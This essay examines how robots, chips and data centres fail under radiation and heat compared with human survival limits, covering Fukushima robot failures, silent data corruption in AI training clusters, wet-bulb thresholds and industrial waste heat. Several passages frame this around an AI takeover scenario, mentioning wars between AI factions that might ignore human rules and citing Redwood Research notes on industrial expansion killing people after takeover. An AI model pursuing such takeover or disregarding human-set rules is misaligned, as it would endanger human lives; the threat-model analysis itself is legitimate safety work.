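On 9 February, a cleaning robot went in with a scraper and a water spray to clear a rail for a second robot. The deposits grew thicker as it advanced. After about two hours, the pictures from both cameras filled with noise and quickly went dark, as Yamaguchi (2017) reported in *Cleaner robot pulled from Fukushima reactor due to radiation*. The operators pulled the robot out while they could still control it. It had moved forward only about a metre, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Radiation level in Fukushima No. 2 reactor measured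 higher*, and TEPCO ended the work seven hours early. TEPCO (2017) gave a second reason that many news stories left out. The robot had run onto the deposits and had cleared only a fifth of the planned area.

The second robot, the Scorpion, went in a week later. It was 54 centimetres long, weighed about 5 kilograms and had to fit through a pipe about 10 centimetres wide. World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel* reports that one of its crawler belts got stuck about three metres from the space under the reactor. TEPCO disconnected its cable and left it there. The Scorpion still returned readings, including a temperature of about 16.5 °C and a dose rate of about 210 Sv per hour. Its recorded fault was mechanical, although news reports often blamed radiation for the failure of both robots.

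### How 650 became 80

TEPCO estimated that the cleaning robot had met 650 Sv per hour. Its cameras were supposed to withstand a total of 1,000 Sv, a limit they would reach in about an hour and a half at that rate. TEPCO told reporters that the figures were consistent with a failure after two hours.

However, the figures were wrong. The plant's earlier record was 73 Sv per hour, according to *Robot Measures Highest Radiation Levels Yet In Fukushima PCV* (Dalton, 2017). Japan's economy ministry had warned in February that the new estimates might contain a large error. TEPCO checked them and published a correction in July, *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017).

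The method estimated the dose rate from the bright specks that gamma rays make in a camera's picture. Engineers counted the specks and compared the count with those from pictures taken at known dose rates. For those reference pictures, they counted only pixels above a brightness of 70. Before the survey, staff lowered the threshold to 50 to check the equipment in weak radiation, and nobody set it back. The software then counted many dimmer pixels as radiation. Correcting this alone cut the estimate from 650 to 180 Gy per hour.

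A second error arose because the engineers had calibrated their scale with cobalt-60, but most of the gamma rays in the vessel came from caesium-137, which produces more noise in the picture at the same dose rate. Correcting for this reduced the estimate from 180 to 80. The Scorpion's reading had a separate error because it was calculated from the difference between two of its four dosimeters, one of which read too high.

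| Measurement | Announced in February | Corrected in July |
|---|---|---|
| Long-pipe camera, late January | 530 Sv/h | 70 Gy/h (range 50–90) |
| Cleaning robot, 9 February | 650 Sv/h | 80 Gy/h (range 50–100) |
| Scorpion, 16 February | 210 Sv/h | 70 Gy/h |

TEPCO also changed the unit to gray because it was measuring the dose equipment absorbed. The new values fit much better with the old record and with the 10 to 100 Sv per hour or more that Kawatsuma and Asama had expected inside the containment vessels.

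At 80 Gy per hour, a person would still receive a lethal dose of 4 Gy in three minutes. An ordinary chip that fails between 50 and 100 Gy would last about 40 to 75 minutes. Equipment that really tolerated 1,000 Gy would last 12.5 hours, but the cleaning robot's cameras failed after two hours.

In two hours the cameras had absorbed about 160 Gy, with a margin of error from 100 to 200 Gy. This is about a sixth of their rating, and almost exactly the dose at which Quince's commercial camera failed in 2011. The inflated dose rate had made it look as if the cameras had performed to specification.

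The cameras may have fallen short of their 1,000 Gy rating, or something they depended on, such as their power supply, may have failed first. Both went dark at about the same time, so a shared weakness of either kind is plausible. Debris thrown up by the scraper could also have exposed them to more radiation than the average suggests, but this is less likely because reaching 1,000 Gy in two hours would have taken an average of 500 Gy per hour, five times the top of TEPCO's range.

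### From 2018 to the robotic arm

In January 2018, TEPCO went back with a simpler device, a camera hanging from a telescopic pipe, which had no crawler belts that could jam. World Nuclear News' *Tepco surveys interior of unit 2 containment vessel* (2018) reports that the survey finished on schedule and found parts of a fuel assembly at the bottom of the vessel.

Cameras remained a weak point. On 17 September 2024, while TEPCO was preparing its first attempt to retrieve melted fuel, the two cameras at the tip of a telescopic rod stopped sending proper pictures. The wiring seemed sound, as TEPCO reported in *2号機燃料デブリ試験的取り出し作業におけるカメラ調査状況について* (2024) that the resistance of the cables and connectors was close to the expected value. The cameras also looked undamaged, according to its *Status of investigation into camera malfunctions during trial fuel debris retrieval* (2024), but they did not recover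 after several days with the power on in a place with less radiation, or after being switched off and on. TEPCO then tried a higher voltage, which also failed.

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation resistance* attributes the loss to electric charge that radiation built up on the camera's circuit board, although it dates the problem to the retrieval itself in November. It also reports that some items fell short of their makers' specifications in later irradiation tests, which makes it more plausible that the 2017 cameras did too.

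Workers had to replace the broken cameras. *2号機燃料デブリ試験的取り出し作業におけるカメラ交換作業について* (2024) describes how TEPCO prepared them to do this while wearing cotton gloves under three layers of rubber ones. Before the second retrieval, in April 2025, TEPCO fitted new cameras at the tip and an improved gripping tool.

The two retrievals brought out about 0.9 grams of debris, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). That is roughly a billionth of the about 880 tonnes in the three reactors. 新华网's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026) gives fiscal year 2037 as the earliest date for large-scale removal from Unit 3.

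Other machines did well in 2026. In March, TEPCO flew tiny drones 21 times inside Unit 3's containment vessel, and their pictures revealed a hole up to 3 metres wide in the bottom of the reactor vessel, Коммерсантъ reported in *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). In April, a fibrescope got inside Unit 2's reactor vessel, according to TEPCO's *2号機既設原子炉水位計装配管を活用したRPV内部調査の結果について* (2026). A fibrescope carries the picture out through glass fibres, so the camera chip can stay outside, away from the strongest radiation.

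On 2 October 2026, TEPCO began using a much larger machine in Unit 2. いわき民報's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026) describes a 4.6-tonne robotic arm, up to 22 metres long, whose use TEPCO had postponed four times. The arm will first clear obstacles and map the vessel, then try to collect several grams of debris.

The next step may be robots controlled by AI. 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium by the end of the year, with drones and pipe-cutting arms among the candidate machines. A robot that can navigate on its own would be less affected when its radio link fails. But the computer that controls it must either travel with the robot, where radiation can reach its memory, or stay outside and rely on a link.

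### What stopped the machines

| Cause | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Control modules of several robots; probably the Joker in the end | Cleaning robot's cameras in 2017; cameras on the telescopic rod in 2024 |
| Mechanical | Graphite in the Joker's tracks | Cleaning robot on the deposits; Scorpion's crawler belt |
| Cable | Scout robot tangled in its own cable | PackBot cable nearly cut by a truck |
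| Communication | None reported | Unreliable radio inside the buildings |
| Water | Robots that stopped after washing | None reported |

Radiation explains only some of these failures, and the confirmed cases at Fukushima are all camera failures. A camera is hard to shield because it has to face the work. Servers have no part that must be exposed in this way, and a data centre can put its chips behind concrete, so the 2017 camera failures are weak evidence of how long a data centre would last. They are better evidence of how long the robots needed to repair it would last.

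The mechanical failures have less to do with radiation and may also occur in other environments. Loose debris can stop a tracked robot in any wrecked building, and a war between AI factions would presumably leave many wrecked buildings. People freed the Joker robot at Chernobyl and prepared to change the broken cameras by hand at Fukushima. Without people, other robots would have to do both jobs.

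Places like the Chernobyl roof and the inside of Unit 2 are also small. In the earlier fallout example, the outdoor dose rate starts at 10 Gy per hour, the lowest figure for Chernobyl, but falls to about 0.2 Gy per hour after a day. A robot that went out then and stayed outdoors for the rest of the two weeks would absorb about 11 Gy. This is below even the 20 Gy limit for construction machines at Fukushima, though it would have stopped the weakest memory module in NASA's tests. An unsheltered person who went out at the same time would absorb 4 Gy in about a day.

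## Can particles that people never notice stop computers?

Computers can also fail at radiation levels that do people no noticeable harm. Neutrons from space pass through everyone constantly, and occasionally one changes a number in a computer. This hardly matters for a single machine, but a job that needs 100,000 chips to work in step could stall if particle radiation rose to somewhere between a hundred and a thousand times its sea-level rate. That increase would not make anyone acutely ill.

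### From a cosmic ray to a wrong number

Cosmic rays are mostly protons that travel through the galaxy at close to the speed of light. When one hits a nitrogen or oxygen nucleus high in the atmosphere, the collision throws out fragments, which hit other nuclei and produce a shower of particles. Less than 1% of the original radiation reaches sea level, according to Texas Instruments. Neutrons cause most of the trouble there, because they have no electric charge and so penetrate matter easily. In New York, about 13 fast neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour. The rate is nearly 20 times higher at 4,000 metres and can be hundreds of times higher at the altitudes where airliners cruise.

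Most of these neutrons pass through a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits the nucleus of a silicon atom and knocks it out of place or breaks it apart. The moving nucleus or its fragments carry electric charge, so they tear electrons loose along their path. If enough of that charge reaches a memory cell, a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse. The cell is undamaged and will correctly store the next value the computer writes there. Radioactive traces in a chip's packaging can also flip bits, and shielding around the computer can't prevent that.

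Servers guard against flipped bits with error-correcting memory, which typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. If one bit has flipped when the computer reads the data back, mismatches in the check bits show which one, and the hardware corrects it. The hardware can detect two flipped bits in the same group but not correct them, and it may miss three or more.

Error-correcting memory has a larger gap, which is that it protects only stored data. If a fault corrupts a calculation, the computer stores the wrong result with check bits that match it. These errors also tend to change more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports on more than 3 million simulator hours of injecting faults into a model of a GPU's circuits. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors that resulted.

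### The Airbus recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude and made an emergency landing in Tampa. Gizmodo's *How Solar Flares Could Have Corrupted an Airbus Plane* cites a US directive that attributed the drop to a malfunction in the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the plane's pitch and roll. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on.

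The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, and European regulators grounded any that airlines had not fixed by 30 November. Most needed only a quick software update in the cockpit (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*), though about 1,000 older jets were harder to fix. Tom's Hardware's *Airbus orders immediate software fix for 6000 A320 jets* describes the update as a return to an earlier configuration known to work. If so, the newer software was as much a cause as the particle, since the older version presumably tolerated the same radiation.

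The Sun's role is uncertain. The largest solar radiation event at ground level in almost 20 years took place on 11 November, twelve days after the JetBlue flight, according to *Last Year’s Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation* (Lee, 2026). Any solar radiation event on 30 October was weaker, and an ordinary cosmic ray could have flipped the same bit on any day of the year. Whatever the particle was, the danger to the passengers came from the aircraft's reaction, not from the radiation.

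### Defective chips are the commoner cause

Particles can cause silent data corruption (wrong results with no error reported), but so can manufacturing defects and chips that have aged badly. A particle strikes at random and leaves the chip undamaged, while a defective chip keeps producing errors until somebody removes it.

Google and Meta drew attention to defective chips in 2021. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), says Google's engineers found "mercurial" processor cores that occasionally miscalculated, and traced corrupted encryption keys, broken database indexes and deleted live data to them. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) reported a faulty processor that made rows disappear from a database, and described methods for finding such faults across hundreds of thousands of machines.

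Meta (2025) later put silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, a thousand times the historical figure of one per million for bit flips of the kind cosmic rays cause. It gave no time period for either figure, so they can't be turned into yearly rates.

The best evidence from AI training comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training and caught 18 cases of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure. All 18 cases recurred on the same GPU, so none appeared to be caused by a passing particle, although one involved a single flipped bit in memory that error correction should have caught but didn't.

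These faults are hard to reproduce. On one GPU known to be faulty, the researchers trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the fault came back a month later. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found only two of eight faulty machines.

Ageing, as well as manufacturing, seems to cause faults. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had found only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared around a year into service. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. This is a problem for machines without repair crews, because a cluster that had no faults when people left it would later develop them.

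### Fifty-four days of training Llama 3

Meta recorded how often the large cluster training its Llama 3 language model stopped, and why. The largest version trained on 16,384 GPUs. In this kind of training, each GPU computes part of an update to the model, and the GPUs combine their results before any of them continues. One stopped GPU can therefore stop the whole job, and a wrong number from one GPU can spread to all the other GPUs.

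*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours:

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a host server | 32 |
| Other memory on the GPU chip | 19 |
| GPU system processor | 17 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 |
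| Everything else | 36 |

(The paper gives the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.)

The first two rows add up to 220 failures, or 1.34% of the GPUs in 54 days, which is about 9% a year. These failures were interruptions, and some of the GPUs may have worked again after a reset, so the share that broke permanently could be lower.

The owner of one GPU could tolerate a 9% chance of trouble in a year. The next table is based on the assumption that failures grow in proportion to the number of GPUs.

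| Average time between events | One GPU | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unexpected interruption | 5.8 years | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Faulty GPU or high-bandwidth memory | 11 years | 5.9 hours | 58 minutes |
| Silent corruption that Meta identified | 400 years | 9 days | 35 hours |

Scaling failure rates in proportion to the number of GPUs gives only a rough estimate. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta, whereas scaling from the Llama 3 record would predict about two days. Presumably those GPUs were less reliable or less well managed. For 131,072 GPUs, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) quotes a projection of 14 minutes between failures, compared with 23 minutes when scaled from the Llama 3 record. Estimates of silent errors agree more closely. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated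 one every week or two while training its Gemini models, and ByteDance's 18 cases work out at one every eight days for a cluster of 10,000.

### What the defences cost

Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a cheap way to check a multiplication. If C is the product of A and B, then

C × **1** = A × (B × **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. In words, adding up each row of C must give the same totals as multiplying A by the row totals of B. This takes far less work than multiplying A and B again. The difficulty is rounding, because AI chips use short, imprecise numbers and the totals never match exactly. Lei and colleagues keep the totals at higher precision, and repeat a suspicious calculation in moments when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

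Training often calculates the same thing twice to save memory, so they also compare the two results. This takes little extra computation and caught 12 of the 18 cases. The whole system slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked only a sample of the multiplications. When it checked every multiplication, the slowdown was at most 2.6% in tests.

Finding the source of an error can take much longer. ByteDance's engineers replay the same training steps on two halves of the cluster and look for differences. Zheng and colleagues found that comparing results only when GPUs exchange data adds about 4% to the running time. Comparing them after every operation, which locates the exact calculation that failed, adds 684%.

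The cluster regularly saves a checkpoint of the model's state, and after a crash it restarts from the last one. Checkpoints work less well against silent errors, because a checkpoint saved after an error contains that error. Meta also warns that restarts will eventually fail if the faulty machine is still in the cluster.

The cost of checkpoints rises quickly as failures become more frequent. If saving takes time S, restarting takes R, and interruptions arrive every M on average, then even with the best possible spacing of saves the share of time lost is about

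√(2S/M) + R/M

The first term covers saving and redoing lost work, and the second covers restarting. Suppose that saving takes 30 seconds and restarting takes 3 minutes. With 3.1 hours between interruptions, as in Llama 3's training, 9% of the time is lost, which fits Meta's report that over 90% of the time went into useful training. With 30 minutes between interruptions, as in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the loss is 28%.

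### How much more radiation a large cluster could bear

In Google's proton beam test, a TPU had one silent error or uncorrectable memory error per 12 rad. An accelerator in the Llama 3 cluster caused or shared in an interruption about once every 5.8 years. As a rough estimate, radiation would cause as many interruptions as everything else combined if each chip received about 12 rad in that time, or 2 rad (0.02 Gy) a year.

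At sea level the rate is far lower. Based on the doses and particle counts in Memon and colleagues' experiment, 12 rad corresponds to roughly 70 million protons per square centimetre. Fast neutrons upset chips about as readily as protons of similar energy, so at 13 neutrons per square centimetre an hour, a single chip would average one error about every 600 years. If Llama 3's GPUs were as sensitive as the TPU, they would have had about four errors in 54 days, equal to 1% of the interruptions.

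This estimate is probably too high. It predicts about five silent errors from particles in ByteDance's 35 million GPU-hours, and Lei and colleagues found none, although their checks covered only part of the work.

Taking it at face value, here is what would happen to a single training job on 100,000 accelerators as particle radiation increased:

| Particle radiation | Time between interruptions | Share of time lost |
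|---|---|---|
| Normal sea level | 30 minutes | 28% |
| 100 times sea level | 15 minutes | 45% |
| 1,000 times sea level | 3 minutes | All of it |

In the last row, errors arrive about as fast as the cluster can restart, so the job makes no progress. The table's figures also depend on the defences catching every silent error. If they don't, a lower level of radiation could ruin the model while the cluster appeared to be working normally.

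Errors would stop the training job long before radiation wore out the chips. Even at a thousand times the sea-level rate, or about 20 rad a year by this estimate, the TPU's memory would take a century to reach the 2,000 rad at which it became irregular in Google's test. People would have a higher risk of cancer but would not get acute radiation syndrome. Airline crews already spend their working lives in neutron radiation hundreds of times stronger than at sea level.

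So people could live with some levels of particle radiation that would stop a giant training job. But the problem would be fairly easy to avoid. Each of ten jobs on 10,000 accelerators would be interrupted a tenth as often as one job on 100,000. A chip that answers questions with a finished model doesn't wait for thousands of others, and at a hundred times the sea-level rate it would have trouble about once in three years instead of once in six. Texas Instruments notes that each metre of concrete cuts the neutron rate about fourfold, so a little over three metres would cancel a hundredfold increase.

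There is also no obvious source that would keep particle radiation that high on the ground. Fallout would not, because its gamma rays rarely flip bits. Solar storms bring particles, but Lee reports that the one in November 2025 raised radiation on a transatlantic flight by only 43%. A storm as large as one in 1956 would be far worse and could give airline passengers a year's worth of radiation in a single flight, according to *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* (Thompson, 2026). But such storms last hours or days, so a cluster could save its work and wait.

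## At what heat do people die, and at what heat do computers stop?

Without air conditioning, even healthy young people are in danger within hours when the air is hot and so humid that their sweat barely evaporates. The newest AI computers can still get rid of their heat in such air, as long as their pumps, fans and power lines keep working. This equipment has sometimes failed in heatwaves that most people survived.

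### Why a body that cannot sweat must overheat

A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat, according to *Global Heat Wave Hazard Considering Humidity Effects during the 21st Century*, and must lose heat as fast as it makes it. In cool air, heat flows out through the skin. In air hotter than about 37 °C, the body absorbs heat instead, and evaporating sweat becomes its only real means of cooling. Each gram that evaporates removes about 2,400 joules, so 150 grams an hour would remove the 100 watts, and more must evaporate in hotter air.

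If the body lost no heat, 100 watts would warm a 70-kilogram person by about 1.5 °C an hour. Core temperature would reach 40.5 °C, a common threshold for heat stroke, in about two and a half hours.

Humidity determines how much sweat can evaporate. To measure this effect, meteorologists wrap a thermometer in wet cloth and blow air over it. The reading is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporating water can reach in that air. It equals the ordinary air temperature at 100% humidity and is much lower in dry air. A wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C occurs at an air temperature of 35 °C with 100% humidity, or about 46 °C with 50% humidity.

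### From 35 °C in theory to 31 °C in the laboratory

In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C as the limit of human survival. For heat to flow out of a 37 °C core, the skin has to be cooler, at about 35 °C. Sweat can't cool skin below the wet-bulb temperature, so at 35 °C that flow stops. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* recounts Sherwood and Huber's calculation that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7 °C before such conditions occurred every year somewhere on Earth.

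The argument assumes an unusually favourable case. According to *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate*, the person must be a healthy, average-sized adult who is fully used to heat, sitting still and naked.

A team at Penn State first tested the 35 °C wet-bulb limit on people in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022). According to Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought*, each of 24 volunteers aged 18 to 34 swallowed a capsule containing a thermometer and a radio, then cycled lightly or walked slowly in a chamber that grew steadily hotter or more humid. The researchers recorded when each volunteer's core temperature began to rise continuously. In humid air, this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6 °C, and below 35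 °C for every volunteer.

In hot, dry air, the volunteers' core temperature began to climb at a wet-bulb temperature of only 25 to 28 °C. They sweated about as much as in humid air, but the hot air heated their skin faster than the sweat could cool it. Wet-bulb temperature is therefore a poor guide to danger in a desert.

These tests took only a couple of hours, and *Revisiting Humidity Ramp Protocols for Assessing Human Heat Tolerance* describes a weakness in fast versions of the method. If the humidity rises faster than the body's temperature can settle, the core temperature lags behind the level it would eventually reach, so the apparent threshold may depend partly on the speed of the test.

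In a trial in Ottawa, reported in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) measured the threshold of each of 12 volunteers, which averaged 32.3 °C. They then kept the same people for up to nine hours at about 33.7 °C, and on another day at about 30.9 °C. In the hotter exposure, core temperatures rose without levelling off and would have reached 40.2 °C within ten hours. In the milder one, they rose so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than 24 hours, or about 35 according to Grist.

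Accounts differ on how many volunteers lasted the nine hours in the hotter exposure. Rizk quotes Meade in *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* as saying that many could not finish, while Grist reports that only a few dropped out.

Two newer trials went up to 35 °C. For *Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) studied immune cells in healthy young adults in Xi'an, who sat in a chamber reading or working at a computer and were given warm drinks and a sandwich. At 32 and 33 °C, participants stayed for the full eight hours. At 34 and 35 °C, they lasted between 2.8 and eight hours before a core temperature of 39 °C, severe symptoms or another safety rule ended the session.

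In *Human physiology at the upper limit of extreme heat exposure*, Cheng, McCahon and colleagues exposed volunteers in Sydney to three combinations of heat and humidity, from very humid air at 38 °C to fairly dry air at 54 °C, all with a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. The volunteers had first spent a week getting used to heat, which meant running for 90 minutes a day at 40 °C, according to the trial's registration, ANZCTR's *Exploring how the human body responds to extreme heat* (2024). Even so, they were on course for heat stroke about four hours sooner in the 54 °C air than in the 38 °C air.

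### How close these limits are to death

All these trials end long before anyone dies, so estimates of the lethal limit come from models, whose results differ. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts the limit between 25.8 and 34.1 °C for young adults and between 21.9 and 33.7 °C for older ones, depending on humidity and sun. But three of the four models compared in *HomoTherm* give limits above 37 °C. Lu and Romps (2023), in *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, also conclude that people in the shade could survive somewhat above 35 °C, although not with a healthy core temperature.

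Much of the disagreement between the higher and lower limits comes from assumptions about skin temperature. Sherwood and Huber assume that skin stays at 35 °C, but it warms along with the core, and warmer skin can lose more heat. A body may therefore settle at a feverish temperature instead of heating up until it dies. This would explain how some people in Xi'an lasted eight hours at 34 or 35 °C.

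Many people are less robust than the volunteers. A 2026 study by Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied age-specific limits to six past heatwaves, assuming six hours of exposure. Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) reports that all six had periods that people over 65 could not have survived in full sun. In Larkana, Pakistan, and Phoenix, Arizona, they could not have survived in the shade either. In Larkana, full sun would have killed even people aged 18 to 35.

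A wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C lasting for days would kill a large part of any population without air conditioning. At 31 °C, most healthy young people could survive a day if they rested and drank enough, but many old people and labourers could not.

### How hot a computer can get

Most processors run safely until parts of the chip reach 85 to 105 °C. Heat flows easily from a chip at 85 °C into air at 45 °C, but a body at 37 °C can lose heat to that air only by sweating.

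Servers still need fairly cool air, because air carries heat poorly and the chips warm it as it passes through. ASHRAE, the American society that sets the usual standards, recommends supplying them with air at 18 to 27 °C. It allows up to 35 °C for a common class of server and 45 °C for the most heat-tolerant class.

Water carries heat much better than air, so it can start out warmer. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, introduced in 2026, accept cooling water at 45 °C. In most climates, a site can cool water to that temperature with fans and radiators, without chillers like those that failed at the hospital in Portsmouth.

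A site that needs cooler water often uses a cooling tower, which works the way sweat does. Warm water trickles down through moving air, and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. The tower can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, just as sweat can't cool skin below it. In practice the water comes out a few degrees, say 4 °C, above that limit.

The next table applies this to the three kinds of air in the Sydney trial, all with a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. It assumes that a dry cooler, a radiator that works without evaporation, cools the water to within 7 °C of the air temperature.

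| Air | Person's time to heat stroke | Water from a cooling tower | Water from a dry cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C, 81% humidity | Longest of the three | 39 °C | 45 °C |
| 46 °C, 46% humidity | About 3 hours less | 39 °C | 53 °C |
| 54 °C, 26% humidity | About 4 hours less | 39 °C | 61 °C |

A system that accepts water at 45 °C could run in all three cases with a cooling tower, and could just manage the first with a dry cooler. Its limit with a tower is a wet-bulb temperature of about 41 °C, 6 °C above the theoretical limit for people and 10 °C above the point where the Penn State volunteers began to overheat. Older servers cooled with outside air would be operating outside ASHRAE's limits in all three cases, because the air is too humid even where it isn't too hot.

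To remove 100 megawatts of heat, however, the cooling tower has to evaporate about 3,600 tonnes of water a day, roughly what a million people drink. In a hot, dry place, a data centre could harm its neighbours by using scarce water long before the heat harmed them.

Computers also have much less time than people when the cooling fails. Without cooling, a mostly metal rack that weighs 1.4 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts would warm by about 10 °C a minute, several hundred times as fast as a person who can't lose heat. It would have to shut down within minutes. But a computer that shuts down in time can restart once the cooling returns, while a person with untreated heat stroke usually dies.

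### The equipment around the chips

On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in Britain passed 40 °C for the first time, cooling failed at data centres that Google and Oracle used in London. Google blamed the extreme heat outside and the simultaneous failure of several redundant cooling systems, and switched off part of the site to prevent damage. Both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital group, also failed that day, and some of its systems took weeks to recover.

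The air that day was dry, with a wet-bulb temperature probably in the low twenties, so a healthy person in the shade with enough water was in little danger. The cooling equipment failed at a temperature that engineers in Phoenix plan for every summer. Such failures depend more on the temperatures a site's designers expected than on the limits of computers, so AI factions that expected a hotter world could buy larger coolers.

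Power lines are harder to replace. A line heats up as it carries current, and it stretches and sags as it gets hotter, so operators limit the current to keep it clear of trees and the ground. If the line may not exceed a set temperature, the current it can carry is roughly proportional to

√(highest line temperature − air temperature)

A power line that must stay below 75 °C and can carry its full rated current in air at 25 °C can carry only 84% of that current at 40 °C and 65% at 54 °C, ignoring sun and changes in wind. Hot weather also raises demand for cooling. During a heatwave in June 2024, two high-voltage lines in the western Balkans short-circuited to vegetation within minutes of each other, and Albania, Montenegro, much of Bosnia and much of Croatia's coast lost power.

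Power stations also produce less in the heat. Gas turbines lose a little under 1% of their output per degree, because warm air is thinner, and solar panels lose about 0.3 to 0.4%. Stations that make steam need cool water to condense it. In the summer of 2025, the French utility EDF shut down a reactor at Golfech because the river Garonne was approaching 28 °C. The reactor could physically have kept running, but French rules protect the river's fish from warmer water, and AI factions might not follow such rules.

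In an air-conditioned building, people and computers both survive any heatwave on record as long as the power stays on. The air conditioning uses the same power lines as the computers, so an outage stops both, and the people may then die from the heat.

### How much energy would heat the planet

Heat from industry itself could in principle warm the Earth permanently, unlike a heatwave. Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface.

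A planet radiates more heat into space as it warms, so added heat raises its temperature until the extra radiation balances the added heat. A reasonable estimate is 1.2 extra watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Warming the Earth by 10 °C therefore takes 12 watts per square metre, which is 300 times humanity's present energy use. How soon industry could reach that level depends almost entirely on how fast it grows.

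| Growth in energy use | Enough for 1 °C (30 times today's use) | Enough for 10 °C (300 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 340 years | 570 years |
| 2% a year | 170 years | 290 years |
| Doubling every year | 5 years | 8 years |

The calculation leaves out greenhouse gases, which would add much more warming if the energy came from fossil fuels. It also assumes that the planet's response is constant and that all the energy is new heat spread evenly over the globe. The times show when energy use would reach the necessary level, but the warming would come later because the oceans take decades or longer to warm up. That delay hardly matters over three centuries, but if energy use doubled every year, warming would not reach the full 10 °C in year eight.

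Ten degrees of warming would be well above the 5 to 7 °C at which Sherwood and Huber expected their limit to be passed somewhere every year. Wet-bulb temperatures in the tropics rise by roughly one degree for each degree of warming there, so places that now peak in the low thirties would peak in the low forties. That is about the highest wet-bulb temperature at which a Vera Rubin system with a cooling tower can run. Machines in the worst places would have trouble too, but nearly everywhere else they could keep running in air that would kill people.

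### Panels, fusion and energy from space

The source of the energy also matters. A fusion plant releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel, and a power beam from solar panels in space brings in energy that would have missed the Earth. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would have arrived anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they absorb light the ground would have reflected.

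The figures below are for panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity and reflect 10%, and for a fusion plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity.

| Source | New heat per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fusion | 2.5 |
| Beamed from space | A little over 1 |
| Panels on bright desert that reflects 35% | 1.25 |
| Panels on dark land that reflects 15% | 0.25 |

Panels add a tenth as much heat as fusion on dark land and half as much on bright desert, where they add no less heat than beamed power.

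Solar panels have a different limit, which is land. Covering all of Earth's land with them would yield about 11 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, averaged over land and sea, which is about 270 times today's energy use. An industry that relied on ground-level solar power would take all the farmland before it warmed the Earth by 10 °C, so people would starve before they overheated.

### Could industry boil the oceans?

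*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests "boiling the oceans" as one way industrial expansion might kill people after AIs had taken control. The author calls the notes low-effort and estimates about a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large share of people after such a takeover.

Literally boiling the oceans would take an enormous amount of energy, because they contain about 1.4 billion billion tonnes of water. At 300 times present energy use, heating all of it to 100 °C would take nearly 3,000 years, and boiling it away another 17,000, even if no heat escaped. Because heat does escape, the planet would stabilize at about 10 °C warmer at that level of energy use, and the oceans would not boil.

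Extra heat can also warm the planet indirectly, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Beyond some point the planet could no longer radiate away as much heat as it receives, and the oceans would eventually evaporate completely. That threshold is uncertain, but a few tens of watts per square metre of extra heat might be enough. Forty watts per square metre would be 1,000 times today's energy use, which we would reach in ten years if use doubled every year. At that rate the oceans would take thousands of years to evaporate, but the heat would kill everyone outside a cooled shelter long before then.

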